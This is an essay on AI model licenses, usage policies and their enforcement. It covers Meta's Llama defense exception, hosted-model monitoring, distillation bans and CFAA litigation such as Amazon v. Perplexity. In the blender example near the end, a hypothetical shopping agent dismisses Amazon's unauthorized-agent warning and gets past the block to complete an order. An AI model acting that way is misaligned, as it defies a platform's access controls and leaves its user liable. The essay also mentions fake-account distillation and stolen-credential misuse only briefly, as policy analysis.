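That same month, Meta changed its policy to give US government agencies access for defense work. A commentary by RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes this as a company apparently ignoring its own principles. The change may also be the best evidence that the ban had restrained some users, because an exception is useful mainly to people who would otherwise obey the rule. IBM's lawyers, for example, asked Crockford for an exception to his ban on using the software for evil.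 Meta's ban may therefore have held back American agencies, which have lawyers and procurement rules, while Chinese military researchers ignored it. But Meta could have made the change to advertise its support for the US government, even if no agency had been waiting for permission.

### Who obeys, and what they give up

Stallman predicted roughly this pattern, and the record from ordinary software supports the part about cautious users. The companies that worried about Crockford's license or the Hippocratic License avoided the restricted software or got permission to keep it, but none of them gave up a harmful activity. There seems to be no well-documented example of a company that kept the software and dropped the forbidden use, which would be a better result for an ethical licensor.

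A licensor can also cite license terms when asking a host to take something down. But Meta's failed takedown requests over its first Llama model concerned unauthorized copying, so they do not show whether a host would remove an app because its users harass people.

A license might have a slower effect by changing what people consider acceptable. Developers seem to influence each other's terms. McDuff and colleagues compared pairs of consecutive words in the behavioral-use clauses of AI licenses and found that most licenses shared at least 10 percent of these pairs with at least one other. BigScience, Meta and Google all restrict harassment in similar language. PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licenses don't allow unethical uses.

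This is evidence of a norm among people who write and recommend licenses, or at least of lawyers borrowing from each other. It doesn't show that users behave differently. Google, Meta and DeepSeek have since released models without such terms, so the norm among developers may already be weakening.

The 996.ICU campaign reached a wider audience. Chinese state media, including *People's Daily*, criticized the 996 work schedule, and Microsoft and GitHub employees published a letter supporting the Chinese programmers. But they were responding to the whole campaign, which would probably have attracted much the same support without a license.

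### Why deterrence is hard to see

A person who reads a license and abandons a plan usually leaves no record of it. Suppose 50 companies want to use a model for something its license forbids. The license dissuades 30, and the other 20 go ahead. If outsiders discover one violation in 20, the public hears about one case. If the license had dissuaded nobody, the public would have heard about two or three. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, even though the license prevented most of the misuse.

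Known cases are also a poor sample. Reuters found out about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. A company that misuses a model secretly may never appear in the record, and neither will one that decides against misusing it. McDuff and colleagues suggest collecting reports of violations from the public, as open-source programmers already do for other license problems. This would reveal more cases, but such reports can be hard to check. When workers blacklisted Chinese employers, some companies forged evidence and inspectors disagreed with the accusers.

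Even if misuse turned out to be rare, the license might not be the reason. Most forbidden uses are also illegal or bad for a company's reputation, and a model may refuse to help with them. Comparing models with and without use restrictions doesn't isolate the license's effect, because the models also differ in ability and attract different users.

### An experiment with labels

Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning people different terms for the same model. They would need a term that forbids something legal, harmless and easy to check. BigScience's license has a suitable one, which forbids leaving machine-generated content unlabeled. Researchers could hire freelance programmers to build a small news site with an open-weight model, and tell them only afterward that the study was about labels.

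| Group | What comes with the model | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A permissive license | How many people add labels anyway |
| 2 | The same license and a polite request to add labels | The effect of knowing the developer's wishes, compared with group 1 |
| 3 | A license that requires labels | The effect of a legal duty, compared with group 2 |
| 4 | The license from group 3 and a notice that the developer checks published sites | The effect of expecting enforcement, compared with group 3 |

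The second group matters because a developer can make a request without a restrictive license, as Microsoft does with its Phi models. If the second and third groups behaved alike, developers could keep a permissive license and add a request. If only the fourth group changed its behavior, the RAIL Initiative would have less reason to think that unenforced terms deter people.

The researchers should record who switches to another model or asks for an exception, and include these people in the results. Otherwise a license that only drove away careless programmers would seem to have made programmers more careful. The same experiment could also measure drift. Each programmer would hand the finished site to a second one for changes, and the researchers would check whether the license came with it and the labels remained.

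If 20 percent of people added labels under a permissive license and 30 percent did under a restrictive one, the researchers would need about 300 people in each group. That would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Serious abuse is much rarer, so detecting a fall in misuse from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would take about 4,700 people in each group. The researchers also couldn't ethically run an experiment that invited people to harass somebody. The results would therefore apply best to ordinary programmers and mild duties, and might well exaggerate the effect on people like D.

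Researchers could use Meta's policy change to study a more serious restriction without running an experiment. They could count the public US defense papers and contract documents that mention Llama before and after November 2024, and do the same for open models that never had a military ban, such as Mistral's early releases. Suppose mentions of Llama rose from 10 a year to 40, while mentions of the other models rose from 10 to 20. The extra 20 mentions of Llama would suggest that the ban had deterred agencies, though some might only reflect publicity around Meta's announcement, and classified work would not appear in the count. Researchers could also check Chinese military papers. Meta's exception did not cover the Chinese military, so if mentions of Llama rose just as much in those papers, the likelier explanation would be that Llama had improved.

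## Restrictions on hosted models and AI agents

The main argument that use restrictions work better on hosted models is that the provider can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests, and cut off people who break the rules. If Meta had kept Llama's weights on its own servers, for example, the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT would have needed an account, which Meta could have closed.

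A provider can close an account without showing a court that its rule was a condition rather than a covenant, that it owns a copyright, or that it lost money. A customer can lose access to the model even for breaking a rule that courts might refuse to enforce, such as a ban on distillation.

### From a rule to a closed account

Suppose C, the programmer who built an app for playwrights, had used Anthropic's hosted Claude model instead of downloaded weights. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to C, who has an account with Anthropic, and also to people who use products like C's. When D uses the app to write abusive messages to a former colleague, D breaks a rule against harassing people. Several things may then happen:

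1. The model refuses, or a separate safeguard blocks the answer. Anthropic notes that a block doesn't by itself mean anyone has broken the policy.
2. If the messages get through, Anthropic's monitoring may detect them later.
3. Anthropic warns the customer, slows or limits the service, or suspends or ends it. It can do any of these if it merely suspects a violation.
4. The customer appeals. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) offer an appeal to anyone who thinks the company has made a mistake.
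5. If a banned customer returns under another account, that is a further violation.

The third step would probably affect C more than D, because C holds the account and Anthropic may not know who D is. Hosting the model therefore gives C a good reason to find and block D, since otherwise every playwright might lose the app. It doesn't settle the legal question of who was supposed to stop D, which Mitchell couldn't tell from the OpenRAIL license.

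OpenAI used to rely more on checking customers in advance. Until October 2022, developers needed its approval before launching an application. The next month it stopped requiring them to register and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring. The policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 requires advance approval for some riskier cases, including law enforcement and intelligence work, and platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the national security requirements as existing principles now written into the policy.

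### Misses, mistakes and privacy

In its October 2025 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its policies. That is far more enforcement than anyone has documented for a license on downloadable weights. But this count doesn't show what share of the misuse OpenAI found, or how many innocent customers it cut off.

A provider sees the text that passes through its servers but often can't see what people do with it. D's abusive messages could pass for dialogue in a play. Someone running a disinformation campaign may ask only for short, friendly posts about a local election, then use them to deceive people on another company's site. Some customers can also keep their requests private, as the US defense department did with Claude Gov.

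When few customers break the rules, it is hard to avoid flagging innocent ones. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are harassing somebody. Its monitoring catches 90 percent of the harassers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 harassers and 4,995 other customers, so about 85 percent of those flagged will have done nothing wrong.

The provider could have employees check each case before it suspends anyone, but they would then be reading the private conversations of nearly 5,000 innocent people. Some of these people might be harassment victims who had pasted in the messages they received to ask for advice. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms allowed the company to analyze material flagged for safety review and to train its enforcement models on that material. A provider has good reason to do this, since better models would flag fewer innocent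 people, but as a result the customers who are wrongly flagged lose the most privacy.

A customer whose appeal fails has few other options. Newman and Sawicki found that a substantial majority of AI tools' terms rule out negligence claims against the provider. Losing an account is a nuisance for somebody who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but it could end C's business.

The rules also restrict much lawful conduct. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, political campaigning and "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic requires researchers to get its authorization before they try to bypass its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley worried about such rules even when companies could enforce them only by suing. The worry is greater for hosted models, because a company can end research into its own safeguards without suing.

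### The rules on agents and competing models

Both companies' policies also cover AI agents and the training of other models.

| Subject | OpenAI's usage policies | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training other models | No using its models or their output to help train a substitute for its own models or services | No using output to train any AI model without permission |
| Passing on access | Platforms that give others direct access need approval | No reselling or relaying access by unauthorized means |
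| Responsibility for agents | No separate rule | Users must make sure that their agents follow the policy, including when the agents use browsers and other tools |
| High-stakes decisions | No automated actions in areas like credit, housing and medicine without human review | A qualified person must review advice and decisions in similar areas |
| Other companies' terms | No separate rule, though breaching another's system is forbidden | No getting around other platforms' safeguards or terms |

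Anthropic added rules on agents in September 2025. Its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) attributed the change to rapid advances in what agents could do. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden uses, such as having an agent track people's online activities without telling them. The current policy also covers agents that control machinery. If an agent operates a factory press that could injure somebody, a qualified person must be able to watch the press and stop it, and something other than the model must enforce limits on the press's force and speed.

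OpenAI's rule on competing models covers more than copying answers. A developer could write pairs of answers, ask OpenAI's model which answer in each pair is better, and train its own model to prefer those, without copying any of the OpenAI model's text. OpenAI forbids this too if the new model is meant to replace one of OpenAI's. The ban also applies to a contractor who prepares the data for someone else, and to a company that collected the OpenAI model's answers for another purpose and later decided to train on them.

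OpenAI defends the rule by arguing that training on a model's output can transfer its abilities without its safeguards. This danger is real, but the rule doesn't closely fit it. The ban applies to a rival even if it adds excellent safeguards, and it may not apply to a developer with no safeguards whose product is too specialized to be a substitute. Anthropic's rule is broader. Read literally, it would stop a hospital from using Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts appointment requests, unless the hospital asked first.

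### Distillation in spite of the bans

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. If the agencies are right, access control failed seriously even though the American companies had banned the practice, ran the models on their own servers, and had a strong commercial reason to look for violations. In February, Anthropic had already attributed millions of interactions to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

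The bans may still have had some effect. The companies would hardly have needed the fake accounts Anthropic complained of if they could have bought access openly. These accounts take time and money to run and can disappear mid-project, though it is uncertain how much this slowed anyone down. According to Reuters, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

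Providers can respond to violations they find. OpenAI requires approval for platforms that resell direct access, and Anthropic bans relaying access. Each rule could make it harder for a distiller to hide behind an intermediary.

### Following the people a provider bans

Providers could find out how much misuse their control over access prevents by tracking what banned customers do next. Suppose a provider closes 1,000 accounts for running scams. Within a month, 600 of the owners return under new names, 250 switch to another company's model or download one, and 150 give up. The provider would report 1,000 closed accounts, but it would have stopped only 150 scammers.

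The provider could estimate the size of the first group from payment details and repeated patterns of use. To find users who moved to a competitor, it would have to compare records with other companies, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do to detect distillation. Nobody could easily count users who switched to downloaded weights.

Even the 150 might have stopped anyway, so the provider would need a comparison group. For minor violations such as spam, it could choose at random who gets only a warning and who also loses access for a week. Both groups would be reminded of the rule, so any larger fall in spam in the second group would come from the loss of access. Randomizing would be indefensible for serious abuse, but if the provider suspends everyone whose risk score is above 90, it could compare people who scored 91 with people who scored 89, since they had probably behaved in much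 the same way.

Outside reviewers should also examine a random sample of accounts, including some that the provider never flagged. Otherwise the study would measure only what happens to the people the provider catches, and would miss the most careful violators.

### Lawsuits over unauthorized access

A provider can sometimes sue without relying on its use restrictions. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI Service and make harmful content. Its claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The court let Microsoft seize a website connected to the scheme, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

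A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) avoids most of the problems that a licensor faces. The CFAA applies even though a thief has never agreed to the terms of service, and whether or not copyright protects the model's output. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the company suing must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

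But the CFAA has a gap much like the one in copyright law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't exceed their authorized access merely by using it for an improper purpose. Microsoft therefore had a good CFAA claim against people who broke in, but it would have had a much weaker one against a paying customer who made the same content from their own account.

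The provider may be able to close the gap by withdrawing permission first. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to use Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop. If a provider closes D's account and tells D not to come back, any later use might be unauthorized access, even though the original harassment was not.

Contract law can also work better for a company that runs its own service. The Ninth Circuit ruled that hiQ, a data company, had not violated the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. But as Ropes & Gray note, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

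### Amazon's ban on outside agents

Websites also restrict the third-party AI agents their customers use. The leading case is about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. When the assistant shops on Amazon, only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon.

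Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its agents could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Writing for Amazon in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued days later. In its complaint, Amazon also cited terms of service that prohibit "data mining, robots" and similar tools, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*. Perplexity replied that customers' passwords stayed on their own computers and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

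In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on the Power Ventures decision and found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit reversed her on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had urged this reading and called the result right both legally and technically. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent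 technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10 the court refused Amazon's request to restore the ban.

The ruling was narrow. Ropes & Gray point out that an agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon directly might be treated differently. The court also left open other claims and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity might still face legal trouble. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, which suggests that Amazon might win on another legal theory.

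Amazon has since relied more on its contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to stop Muse from shopping on Amazon. Muse's users saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

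Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains why Amazon used its terms. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask named automated visitors to stay out, but Muse didn't give a name. The August ruling had also removed the CFAA as an option.

So a website may, at least for now, forbid agents in its terms and try to block them, but it may not be able to use hacking law against the company that made the agent. Retailers' policies differ. Walmart welcomes agents, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), while Williams Sonoma allows only its own, an "AI Sous Chef" named Olive, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen* (2026).

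The retailers' motives are probably mixed. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and an outside agent bypasses the advertisements and recommendations on Amazon's pages. Sun's rule about kiosks also had both technical and commercial reasons.

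### One blender, three agreements

Suppose Tom asks an agent built on Claude to buy him a blender for less than $150, using his American Express points if he has enough. He gives it his passwords and leaves it to work unsupervised. Three companies' terms apply to what the agent does, and Tom hasn't read any of them.

| Company | Its position on the agent | What it can do quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tom is responsible for what the agent does, and it may not get around other platforms' terms | Limit or close Tom's Claude account |
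| Amazon | Customers may not use unauthorized AI agents | Block the agent or close Tom's store account |
| American Express | An agent that signs in with Tom's credentials may be unable to connect | Refuse the connection |

The agent fails to sign in to American Express, so it goes to Amazon to pay by card. Amazon displays its warning about unauthorized agents, but the agent closes the message, gets past the block, and orders the blender. Tom has probably broken Amazon's terms, because he accepted them when he opened his account and the agent was acting for him. Not having read the terms is usually no defense to a contract claim. He has probably broken Anthropic's policy as well, so he could lose his Claude account for violating his agreement with Amazon.

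If the agent had opened a new store account and clicked "I agree", Tom would probably still be bound by the terms. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Federal law requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. That would be easy to show if Tom had asked for a purchase that required an account, but harder if the agent had also signed him up for a monthly delivery of smoothie powder. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions.

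Tom also bears most of the risk if the agent orders ten blenders by mistake. Under Anthropic's terms, users acknowledge that an agent's actions may contain errors or differ from what they intended. Sun's later nuclear clause contains a similar acknowledgement. OpenAI's requirement of human review wouldn't help Tom either, because a blender isn't a high-stakes purchase.

This result seems backwards in one respect, because Anthropic can train its agents to stop when a site tells them to leave, while Tom was at lunch and never saw the message. Amazon might therefore prefer to sue the agent's developer, as Blizzard sued the maker of Glider instead of the players who used it. Amazon could argue that the developer knowingly helped customers break their agreements. The August ruling leaves room for such a claim, especially if Amazon has already asked the developer to keep its agents away.

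Agents might eventually make people more likely to obey terms of service. Hardly anyone reads them now, but an agent could read all three agreements in a few seconds, tell Tom that Amazon doesn't allow it, and suggest buying the blender at Walmart. Whether it does depends on how its developer trains it.

### An agent with no provider

Now suppose Tom runs his agent on his own computer with Gemma 4, whose license has no use restrictions. The first row of the table no longer applies. Nobody monitors what he asks the agent to do, and he doesn't need an account that Google could close. If he had chosen Llama 4 instead, he would have accepted Meta's acceptable use policy, but Meta would be no more likely than Google to find out what he used the agent for.

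The other two rows still apply, because Amazon and American Express control their own services. Amazon can still block the agent or close Tom's account, whichever model he uses. Enforcement is harder in some ways, because the agent may look like an ordinary browser and no company operates it. Amazon couldn't ask an operator to stay out of its store, as it asked Meta, and would have to deal with each customer separately.

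Much the same is true of harassment. If D generates the abusive messages with downloaded weights, no model provider can intervene. But D still needs an email or social media account to send them, and the company that provides the account can close it. That company will see only the messages D sends, and only after the model has written them.

Some uses don't require anyone else's service. For example, someone who has their own traffic cameras and runs a downloaded model on their own computer can track drivers without signing in to anything.
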